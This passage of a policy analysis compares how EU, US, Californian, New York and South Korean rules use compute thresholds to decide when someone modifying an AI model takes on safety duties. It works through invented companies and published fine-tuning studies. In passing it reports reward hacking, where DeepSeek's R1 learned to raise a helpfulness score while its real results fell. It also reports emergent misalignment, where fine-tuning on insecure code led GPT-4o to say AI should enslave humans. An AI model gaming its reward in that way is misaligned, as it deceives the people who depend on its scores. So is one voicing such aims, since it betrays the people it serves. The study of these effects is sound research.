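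| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Training; unclear for fine-tuning | Condition for reporting | No | Not mentioned | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million, or 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning | Training and fine-tuning, separately | Definition | No | Developer above the fine-tuning line | State agency |
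| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Original training plus later modifications | Definition | No | Depends on whose compute counts | Legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | All training-related computation, under the draft notice | Definition with three conditions | No presumption, but a company can dispute each condition | All duties if the modification brings the AI into scope, under the draft notice | New decree |

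The three companies below are invented. The costs use Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip prices and exclude salaries.

### Company A: a travel agency

Company A downloads an open model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tunes it on customers' emails with 10^20 FLOP. The fine-tuning costs about $70 in chip time and adds 0.014% to the original compute.

None of the compute thresholds makes A responsible for the model. Under the EU's one-third rule, A would have to use 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2,300 times what it used. Even the fixed threshold in the AI Office's April 2025 draft was 33 times what A used. The American and Korean laws do not apply either, because the modified model's total compute is less than 1% of 10^26 FLOP. A probably retrained all the parameters, which would match an example in the Korean guidelines, but this has no effect under Article 32 because the model is so far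 below the compute threshold.

This is the right answer for a travel agency that wants politer emails. But the answer would be the same under every compute threshold if A had instead spent its $70 removing the model's safeguards. Only the EU's open-ended standard of a significant change might then apply.

A's use of the model could still create duties in Korea, which has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare. Eichen notes that, under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer. So if A used the model to decide whom to hire, it could have a developer's duties without training the model any further.

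### Company B: a maker of coding tools

Company B takes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly to train it to write software. This is three times as much compute as the original developer used, and it brings the total to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. B spends about $10 million on chips.

In the EU, B has the heaviest duties. It used nine times the compute set by the one-third rule, so the Commission will expect it to act as a provider. The original model's compute was half the systemic-risk threshold, but the total after B's modification is twice the threshold. B therefore has to notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

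B has no frontier-model duties in California, New York or South Korea because the model's total training compute is a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. This is true regardless of whose compute counts or how dangerous the model is. Executive Order 14110 would not have applied for the same reason. SB 1047 would not have applied because the original was not a covered model, and B's own compute was only half the fine-tuning threshold anyway.

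The level of the thresholds explains most of this gap. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, as industry has asked, B would still be a provider under the one-third rule, but it would have only the lighter duties of a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model.

### Company C: a security firm

Company C takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it to find and exploit software flaws. The chips cost about $28 million. The added compute equals 20% of the original and brings the total to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

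**Under the EU's one-third rule, C is probably not a provider.** C used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to use about 6.7 × 10^25 to reach a third of the original model's training compute. A new model trained from scratch with C's compute would have been at four times the systemic-risk threshold. C is treated more lightly because it started with a model that was already among the largest in the world.

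C's position depends on knowing the original figure. If the developer kept it secret and C could not estimate it, the fallback for systemic-risk models would apply, and C used 12 times that amount of compute. The April 2025 draft would have applied the same fixed amount even if C had known the original figure.

**Under SB 1047, C would have been a developer.** The original model was covered, and C's fine-tuning exceeded both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. C would have needed its own safety protocol, annual audits and the ability to shut the model down.

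**Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, C's status depends on whose compute counts.** On the wide reading, C is a frontier developer because the modified model's total compute is 2.4 × 10^26. On the narrow reading, which is probably the better one, C has no duties because its own compute is only 40% of the threshold.

If C has $80 million in revenue, it would not need a catastrophic risk framework under either reading. With $800 million, it might need one in both states. It might also have to register in New York, which has begun registering companies before its law takes effect in January, according to 김. A large company in C's position therefore has to choose a reading before any court or regulator has ruled on one.

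**In South Korea, C may have all the duties or none.** The original model alone meets the compute condition, so the outcome depends on the other two conditions. Suppose the original was advanced but the ministry did not think it posed a widespread risk. If C's training creates such a risk, C has brought the model into scope and takes on every duty in the draft notice.

If the original model was already dangerous enough to be in scope, C has made it more dangerous but hasn't brought it into scope, so the draft's rule on modifiers does not seem to apply. C could then have fewer obligations than if it had started with a less dangerous model. The ministry could avoid this odd result by treating C as a developer. Eichen reports that, under the decree and guidelines, developing an AI includes modifying it in a way that significantly affects its performance.

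These differences would affect whether and how soon C had to report an accident caused by its model. The Korean draft requires a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident, another seven days after that, and a final one within 15 days of the first. New York allows 72 hours and California normally allows 15 days. If C falls outside all these laws, none of these deadlines apply to it, and the original developer may not know about the accident.

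### A share of the original or a fixed amount

B is a provider under the EU's one-third rule but would not have been a developer under SB 1047, and the reverse is true of C. This is because B used far more compute relative to the amount used to train its original model, while C used more in total.

A relative threshold tends to miss expensive modifications of the largest models and include cheap modifications of small ones. A company that added 40% to the training compute of A's original model would meet the EU's criterion after spending about $200,000, while C spent 140 times as much without meeting it. The cheap cases are less of a burden because the EU places only light duties on companies that modify ordinary models. But C's model is one of those for which safety duties matter most.

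A fixed amount has the opposite weakness, because B could triple or quadruple a model's training compute without reaching SB 1047's figure. A fixed amount can also cover routine work on the largest models. For a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 FLOP is only 1.5% of the original training compute, which a company might use just to keep the model up to date.

Lawmakers could combine the two by applying the lower of a third of the original compute and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That rule would cover B and C but not A. It would still treat some routine updates of very large models as new models, so it would be better suited to a duty to notify and test than to a full set of safety duties.

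### The modifier's share or the combined total

If A fine-tuned C's original model instead of its own, the wide reading of SB 53 would make A a frontier developer, like the hotel chain that trained a model on guest emails. A would have no new duties under the EU's one-third rule or SB 1047, which measure the modifier's own work.

Counting only the modifier's share creates a different problem. In the example of 9 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the finished model is over 10^26 but neither company's share is. On the narrow reading of California's SB 53, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer. Counting the total would avoid this, but it would place every duty on whichever company trained the model last, even if that company contributed less than a fifth of the compute.

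The Korean draft is a sensible attempt to avoid both errors. It requires both that the total meet the threshold and that the modification be substantial, so A would not be covered and the company that added 2 × 10^25 might be. But the draft doesn't define "substantial", and it applies only to modifications that bring an AI into scope, so it may not cover C.

A combined total is also harder to calculate, because a modifier needs the original developer's figure. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's draft guidelines described three ways to measure compute: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. A modifier has logs only for its own training, so it would have to estimate the rest.

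### Compute alone or with other conditions

When a law requires several conditions at once, each added condition can only narrow its coverage. South Korea's extra conditions exempt the developer of a large but harmless model, which California's law would still cover. They don't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold. EU law allows exceptions in both directions: a model above the threshold can be exempted, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

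The Korean conditions also remove much of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. C can calculate its total compute before it rents any chips, but it may not know whether the modified model poses a widespread risk until it has tested it. According to Eichen, the company must submit its safety documents within three months of determining whether its system qualifies. A company that takes longer to make that determination therefore seems to benefit from a later deadline.

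Conditions based on money are easier to check, but they have little to do with danger. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts a small company from the requirement for a full safety framework, even if its model is as capable as a large company's. A condition based on training cost reflects the amount of training more closely, but it covers less training as chips become cheaper. If prices fell by two-thirds, C's training would cost less than $10 million and no longer meet SB 1047's fine-tuning condition, even though the model would be the same.

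### A definition, a presumption or an open test

If B's model turns out to be mediocre, B can try to rebut the EU's presumption. B could not do so under a definition like California's with the threshold set at 10^25.

A presumption therefore corrects some mistakes above the threshold, but only for companies that can afford to gather the evidence. It also gives them a reason to make their models look weak, so the regulator may wrongly accept a rebuttal. A definition avoids this problem and costs less to administer, but its mistakes remain until lawmakers change the number. South Korea has no presumption, so the ministry would ordinarily have to show that all three conditions apply. That favours developers, who know much more about their models than the ministry does.

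An indicative criterion can cover modifications it should exclude and miss ones it should cover, and still allow the right result, but it makes that result less certain. C's share is 20%, below the one-third threshold, but it spent $28 million making a systemic-risk model better at breaking into computer systems. The Commission could reasonably argue that this is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the percentage. If C had spent the same amount teaching the model Finnish, its share would be the same, but the Commission would have much less reason to look into it.

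## How well compute predicts what a modification does

The one-third rule assumes that a company using a lot of compute has probably changed the model significantly, and that a company using little probably hasn't. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second fails in several well-documented cases. In two of them, researchers used a smaller share of the original compute than Company A, the invented travel agency that wanted politer emails.

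### Large changes from little training

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had made by modifying Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It modified them by distillation, with a version of R1 as the teacher.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The company had an intermediate version of R1 attempt a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, several times each and kept only the correct answers. That gave about 600,000 examples, each with the full reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned each base model on the whole set two or three times.

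The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.3 billion tokens in all, or 12.9 billion for three passes. One of the base models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it took about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.29 × 10^10) ≈ 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

DeepSeek's modification used 0.09% of the original model's training compute. It would have had to use almost 400 times as much to reach one third of the original compute. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, the chips cost about $430.

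The distilled models did better than the versions that Meta and Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they also outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% after distillation and 47% after direct reinforcement learning.

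Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, needed far less data. They gathered 59,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model, picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Even if the chips had run at full speed the whole time, that would be only

16 × (26 × 60) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

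Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the original model, so the modification added at most 0.0007%. The usual 6 × P × D formula, with roughly 5,000 tokens per example and five passes, puts the addition at about a fifth of that. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%. That is only seven more correct answers on a 30-problem test, but the model also improved on graduate-level science questions.

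When the same researchers tried other selections of data, the choice of problems affected the AIME score much more than the length of training. Training on a random 1,000 problems, for about the same compute, brought the score to only 36.7%, and 1,000 chosen for variety alone left it at 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 took more than 50 times as much chip time and brought the score to 53.3%, one more correct answer than with s1's own 1,000.

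Training can also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

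In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The amount of training was about the same each time, so a compute count could not have been used to distinguish the harmful modification from the harmless ones.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but the researchers also found a weaker version of the effect in an open Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The original Qwen model was trained on at least 18 trillion tokens. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, the fine-tuning data comes to 6 million tokens, or about 0.00003% of that amount. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Modifiers can also weaken a model's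 safeguards with very little training.

Erben and colleagues give two more examples. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after further training using about 2% of its original compute. Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama, gained much less from a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. That round used about a hundred-thousandth of the original compute and raised the model's average score across many tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

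| Modification | Share of original compute | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-parameter Qwen | about 0.00003% | Some misaligned answers on unrelated subjects |
| s1 | at most 0.0007% | AIME from 26.7% to 50% |
| Tülu 405B, preference training | about 0.001% | Average score from 58.2 to 61.2 |
| Company A (invented) | 0.014% | Politer emails |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 0.06% to 0.09% | Better than Meta's own tuned version |
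| 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model | about 2% | School mathematics from 45% to 68% |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | about 300% | Cursor's own coding test from 36.0 to 61.3 |

The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the size of the change clearly does not follow the share of compute. Only Cursor's share is above one third.

### Whether the ability was already there

A defender of compute thresholds could reply that these modifications added hardly any ability. On this view, pre-training had already given the Qwen model most of the mathematics it needed, and 1,000 examples taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of the inner workings of fine-tuned models. Both found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has.

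DeepSeek's results support this. The company trained all its student models on the same examples, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, while the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. The difference comes from the base models. Erben and colleagues also report that small models that do well on one kind of problem after fine-tuning seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

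This explains why so little training can do so much, but it doesn't make the assumption correct. The Commission's test is whether the model has changed significantly, regardless of where the ability came from. If a model can solve a problem in practice only after the modification, it matters little to anyone at risk that the ability was latent. The original developer's tests may also have missed that ability.

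### Heavy training with modest effects

The opposite error would be a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute and changes little. In theory this is easy to produce. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. For a third more compute, that gives

(4/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 0.96,

a reduction in error of about 4%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the law assumes that the developer enlarges the model as well as the data, and a modifier usually keeps the model the same size. A company that simply carried on the original training with more text of the same kind could therefore meet the Commission's criterion with a model that few users could tell from the old one.

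Few companies would pay for that, though. They train further because they want something the original doesn't do well, and they often get it with much less than a third of the original compute. In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, mostly Japanese, which is 5% of the 2 trillion Meta used. The model became much better at Japanese and somewhat worse at English. A company that used 40% on a smaller language, as in the earlier Finnish and Estonian example, might get a large change in that language and hardly any elsewhere. Whether that change counts as significant is a legal question that can't be settled from the percentage.

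More training can make a model worse at some things. DeepSeek-AI describes a run in which a second model scored R1's answers for helpfulness. The scores kept rising while R1's results in programming contests fell, because R1 was learning to get high scores rather than to give better answers. DeepSeek-AI therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Composer 2, the best-known modification to use more than one third of the original model's training compute, gained a lot on Cursor's own test but perhaps almost nothing on one public test. Still, it would be surprising if a company used three times the original developer's compute and changed nothing important. A figure above one third is fairly good evidence of a significant change, but a lower figure is only weak evidence that the change was insignificant.

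### Distillation and the uncounted teacher

Part of the reason DeepSeek's students look so cheap is that the count leaves out the expensive part. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours producing the examples. At the chips' full speed with 8-bit numbers, that is at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5% of Llama 8B's original compute. The teacher was far more expensive. DeepSeek built R1 on its model V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and which the company trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

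6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same modification took 0.09% of the original compute if only the student's training counts, up to about 5% if generating the examples also counts, and about 460% if the teacher's training counts too. The EU leaves out the teacher's training under both of its definitions.

Pistillo and Villalobos, like Curl, see distillation as a loophole in thresholds for new models too. They estimate that it can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to ten. That is probably the upper end. In one of their comparisons, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half. Several of their other examples show that the student is smaller than the teacher, but not that it is equally good.

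As a remedy, they propose that a law either cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models (10^24 FLOP in the EU).

Either could work for a laboratory that distills its own model, but neither would do much to cover modifiers. R1's compute was well below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk line, so a rule that applies only when the teacher is above that line would not have covered R1's students. Lowering the one-third criterion tenfold, to about 3.3%, would not have covered the distilled Llama either, because DeepSeek used nearly 40 times less compute than that lower threshold. A modifier that learns from another company's model, as the s1 researchers did, usually cannot find out how much compute went into it.

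### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Developers now use a larger share of compute on training after pre-training. For Llama 3 405B, this later training used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For Composer 2.5, it used most of the total compute, much of it for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3. The company reports that this raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% and took about 101,000 chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3, so the improvement took less than 4% extra chip time. All of R1's training, including R1-Zero and the creation of training examples, took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total. Erben and colleagues' second-hand estimate that later training made up 20% of R1's compute may therefore be too high,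 although chip time is only an approximate measure of FLOP.

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute because the model has to produce its own training material. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and each could run to tens of thousands of tokens. AlphaGo Zero, an older program that plays the board game Go, is a more extreme example. For each move it made in training, searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues, while learning from the move took about 10^11. A law that left out the search would exclude more than 99% of this compute.

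This trend helps the one-third rule in one respect, because the rule will identify the most ambitious modifiers if they use compute as heavily as Cursor does. But researchers know much less about how ability grows with reinforcement learning than with pre-training, and the growth is not always smooth. R1-Zero's score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers, but a regulator looking only at the compute total would have seen nothing unusual then.

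### Computation at the time of use

A model can also do better without further training if it uses more computation when it answers, known as inference-time or test-time computation. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on a single attempt, but scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The s1 researchers' software added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, and the model often went on to check its work. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 56.7%.

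Pistillo and Villalobos draw on work by Epoch AI to estimate how far compute used to answer requests can replace training compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request has about the same effect as using 100 times the training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Answers in those fields are often easy to check, so a system can generate thousands of attempts and keep one that works.

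Ansari compares the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the revoked American order and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of them counts computation at the time of use. He also points to "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools, remember earlier work and act in repeated steps. A company that builds better scaffolding can turn a modest model into a capable agent, but the one-third rule does not count this as a modification.

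Pistillo and Villalobos would raise a model's compute count if it regularly used far more compute per request than normal. A 10^24 FLOP model that used a thousand times the normal amount would be treated as a 10^26 FLOP model. They admit that this would be hard to enforce, since hundreds of models are large enough for the method to matter. At a thousand times the compute, a request that normally costs one cent would cost $10, which is too much for most chatbots but not for someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

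Erben and colleagues disagree. They think inference-time techniques fall outside a threshold aimed at model developers, because the companies that use a model adopt them afterwards. They would count the compute these techniques use only when it is part of training. This seems the better answer for a training threshold, because a developer cannot know how long its customers will let the model run, and a customer can change that from one request to the next. But the law then needs another way to deal with a company that makes a model much more capable without training it.

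### More ability from the same compute

Training methods also improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The 16-month figure that Reason Foundation applied to California's law is outside that range.

Progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated from this record that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws would have implied a slowdown. The record covers only one company and one kind of text, so the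 trend may not hold across the industry. If it does, the ability that a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP represents is changing faster than legislators have been reviewing the threshold.

A ratio avoids this problem only if the original developer and the modifier train at about the same time, so that both benefit from the same methods. Suppose a company modifies a two-year-old model. If the compute needed for a given result has halved every eight months, it has halved three times since the model was trained, and each FLOP the modifier uses achieves as much as eight of the original developer's. The modifier would then get the effect of a third of the original training with about 4% of the original compute.

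This probably overstates the effect, because some improvements are in the model's design, and a modifier has to keep most of the original design. But a modifier can still use better data and better reinforcement learning. For example, DeepSeek trained its student models on R1's reasoning, which Meta could not have used to train Llama 3.1 because R1 did not yet exist.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

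The best-known criticism of compute thresholds was published in July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too unstable to regulate by. Hooker wrote that smaller models often outperformed larger ones, and that the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 had no clear scientific basis, would soon be out of date, and ignored data quality, better training methods and the computation a model uses when it runs.

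Two months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and much of what has happened since supports her argument. Small models have kept outperforming older, larger ones. But developers have also kept spending more on their largest training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if compute no longer mattered.

Erben and colleagues accept her point that small models will reach abilities that once took far more compute, but note that the Commission can designate such models individually, so the threshold doesn't have to cover every dangerous one. They also agree with her that nobody gave a clear justification for the numbers. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. A regulator can also update the rules for counting compute as methods change.

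There is also evidence that compute still predicts general ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute had clearly lower error in predicting text. Compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. It is therefore good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely.

### The replies applied to modifiers

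A crude compute filter can work for new models because low compute limits what they can do. A model trained from scratch with 10^20 FLOP will not be able to help design a weapon, whatever data it is trained on. A modified model can be far more capable than the compute spent on the modification suggests, because most of its ability comes from the original training. The filter can therefore miss small modifications that make a capable model dangerous, which are the ones it is most important to catch.

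Lowering the threshold does not help. The s1 researchers used at most 0.0007% of the original model's training compute, and Company A, the travel agency, used 0.014%. A threshold low enough to cover s1 would also cover Company A and almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model.

Modified models tend to be stronger when more compute has gone into them in total, counting both the original training and the modification. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is stronger than its smallest one mainly because Alibaba had used more compute on the base model. A combined total, like the EU's cumulative count or the Korean one, is therefore a reasonable first guess at what a modified model can do, but it doesn't show what the last company to train the model changed.

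Amending the counting rules helps least. The corrections Pistillo and Villalobos propose mostly multiply the compute figure by a small number. Apart from the correction for inference, the largest is a tenfold adjustment for distillation, but the gap between one third and the cases in the table ranges from a factor of about 17 to about a million.

One problem with Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% line for fine-tuning is that they derived it from a scaling law for more pre-training on ordinary text, not for training on a few thousand examples chosen to teach one skill. DeepSeek's student models improved detectably with less than a hundredth of the compute at that line. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention an exception, a method that greatly improves a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

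Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small operations out of their detailed records if these add up to less than 20% of the total. For a new model, this saves work and hardly affects the result. For a modifier, it would leave out every modification in the table except Cursor's. They acknowledge this problem and say the regulator should still be able to ask about such operations, because techniques that use little compute can strengthen the abilities that matter for systemic risk.

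In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and trains the result, which uses 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. To allow for this, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds for new models, in the EU to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third rule for modifiers needs no such change, because expanding a model can still take far more than a third of its original compute. In one of their examples, the small model accounted for only 1% of the total compute, so a modifier that expanded it would use about a hundred times the original compute.

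Erben and colleagues describe how compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies stopped training new base models and instead improved existing ones with cheap later training. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Cursor's spending suggests that they are still right about the frontier, since a company that could get a leading coding model for a few hundred dollars would not have used several times Moonshot's compute. But most modifiers already improve existing models cheaply, so the one-third rule already faces a problem that, for the industry as a whole, is still a risk regulators can watch for.

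Pacchiardi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for technical reasons. Training methods differ so much in efficiency that nobody can infer a change in behavior from compute without knowing the method. It also matters whether a modification adds or removes a skill, since removing one is much easier. Compute per token depends on the method too. A company that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones uses about four operations per parameter and token instead of six. It therefore reaches one third of the original training compute only after training on half as many tokens as the original developer, not a third as many.

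They suggest that regulators test the few most common methods one at a time. Researchers would apply each method to several models in varying amounts and measure how much the behavior changes. A method would get a compute threshold only if compute predicted the change. The proposal is sensible, but it may fail even for a single method. The s1 researchers held the method, the base model and the number of examples constant, and the resulting model's AIME score still varied between 26.7% and 50% depending on which 1,000 problems they chose.

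## Triggers other than compute

A regulator that can't infer a change in a model's behavior from compute could measure the change directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose ways to do this in one of six studies on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. They think there is no objectively right point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they leave policymakers to decide how much change is enough.

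### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores, one for each of four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. These abilities come from a companion study, the Joint Research Centre's *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

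The test, called ADeLe, is a set of more than 16,000 questions from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). A language model has rated how much of each ability every question demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. When scoring an ability, evaluators leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a weakness in reading, for example, doesn't lower the score for reasoning.

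To compare two profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's score and m the modified model's. Suppose a company trains a model to solve engineering problems, with these invented results:

| Ability | Original | Modified | Difference |
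|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The L1 distance is 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2. For comparison, Burden and colleagues give average scores of 3.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.33 for its reasoning model o1, so they are at least 5.7 apart. Two Llama models with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters average 3.63 and 3.73, so they could be as little as 0.4 apart.

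Another option is to use only the largest single difference, here 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it adds up over successive modifications. If a second company raises the model's search score by 0.8, the L1 distance from the original grows to 2.0, while the largest single difference is still 0.8. The L1 distance would therefore help with chains of modifiers, which the one-third rule handles badly. The distances add up exactly only if the modifications affect different abilities or change the same ability in the same direction. The distance correctly shrinks if the second company undoes the first one's work.

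Measurement errors can add up too. An error of 0.1 in each ability could produce a distance of 0.4 between two identical models, so a legal threshold would have to be well above that. The L1 distance also counts losses of ability as much as gains. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep documentation accurate, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities might prefer to count only the gains.

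### Comparing answers with CAPA

Two models can have the same profile and still answer individual questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study what happens when language models grade or train one another.

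CAPA is the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the simple version, c_obs is the share of multiple-choice questions on which both models choose the same option, right or wrong. The chance level, c_exp, is the share on which two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and every question has k options,

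c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

Suppose the original and modified models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 88. Then c_exp is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.75.

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the models agree only as often as unrelated models would, and −1 means perfect disagreement. Two models score −1 if, for example, they always choose opposite answers to yes-or-no questions and each is right half the time. A modified model should normally score well above 0, and a regulator would treat it as new if its CAPA fell below some threshold.

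The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it captures changes in confidence. But a model that is uncertain about its answers scores below full agreement even with an exact copy of itself, which is awkward for a legal test. If a model always gives the right option 70% and each of three wrong ones 10%, its c_obs against an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its c_exp is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator would have to compare the original with itself first, or use the simple version, which is less predictive of how models behave in use, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues.

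CAPA and capability profiles can point in opposite directions:

- **Same profile, different answers.** A modified model loses 20 of the original's 70 correct answers and gains 20 others of the same difficulty. Its profile is unchanged, but CAPA is at most 0.17, close to the value for an unrelated model.
- **Different profile, same answers.** On 1,000 questions, a modified model differs from the original on only 20, all hard reasoning problems that it now gets right. If the test has 50 problems at that level and the model's score on them rises from 40% to 80%, its reasoning ability moves up past that level. Yet with 700 correct answers before and 720 after, CAPA is 0.96.

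Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks. But that dependence can be useful for assessing modified models. If a security firm trains a model to break into computer systems, the model's four broad scores may barely change, while questions about hacking would show the change.

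Both methods can miss a change in what a model tends to do. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample record of a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Such a model might know as much medicine as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies, or "propensities", to the profile but leave this to future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since addressed how to measure them.

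### Proxies for a change in behavior

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also look for measures of the modification that might predict the test results. They first exclude changes that cannot affect the model's behavior, such as storing it in another format. They also exclude better prompts and added tools, because these change the system around the model.

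The possible proxies for fine-tuning are money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how many parameters it affects. The type of fine-tuning also matters. A company can train a model on example answers, rewards, another model's outputs or plain text, and it can update every parameter or only a few. Some modifications, such as quantization, have fewer proxies. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. It has no meaningful cost, compute or data figure in the study's scheme, so the only proxy is how many digits the company removes.

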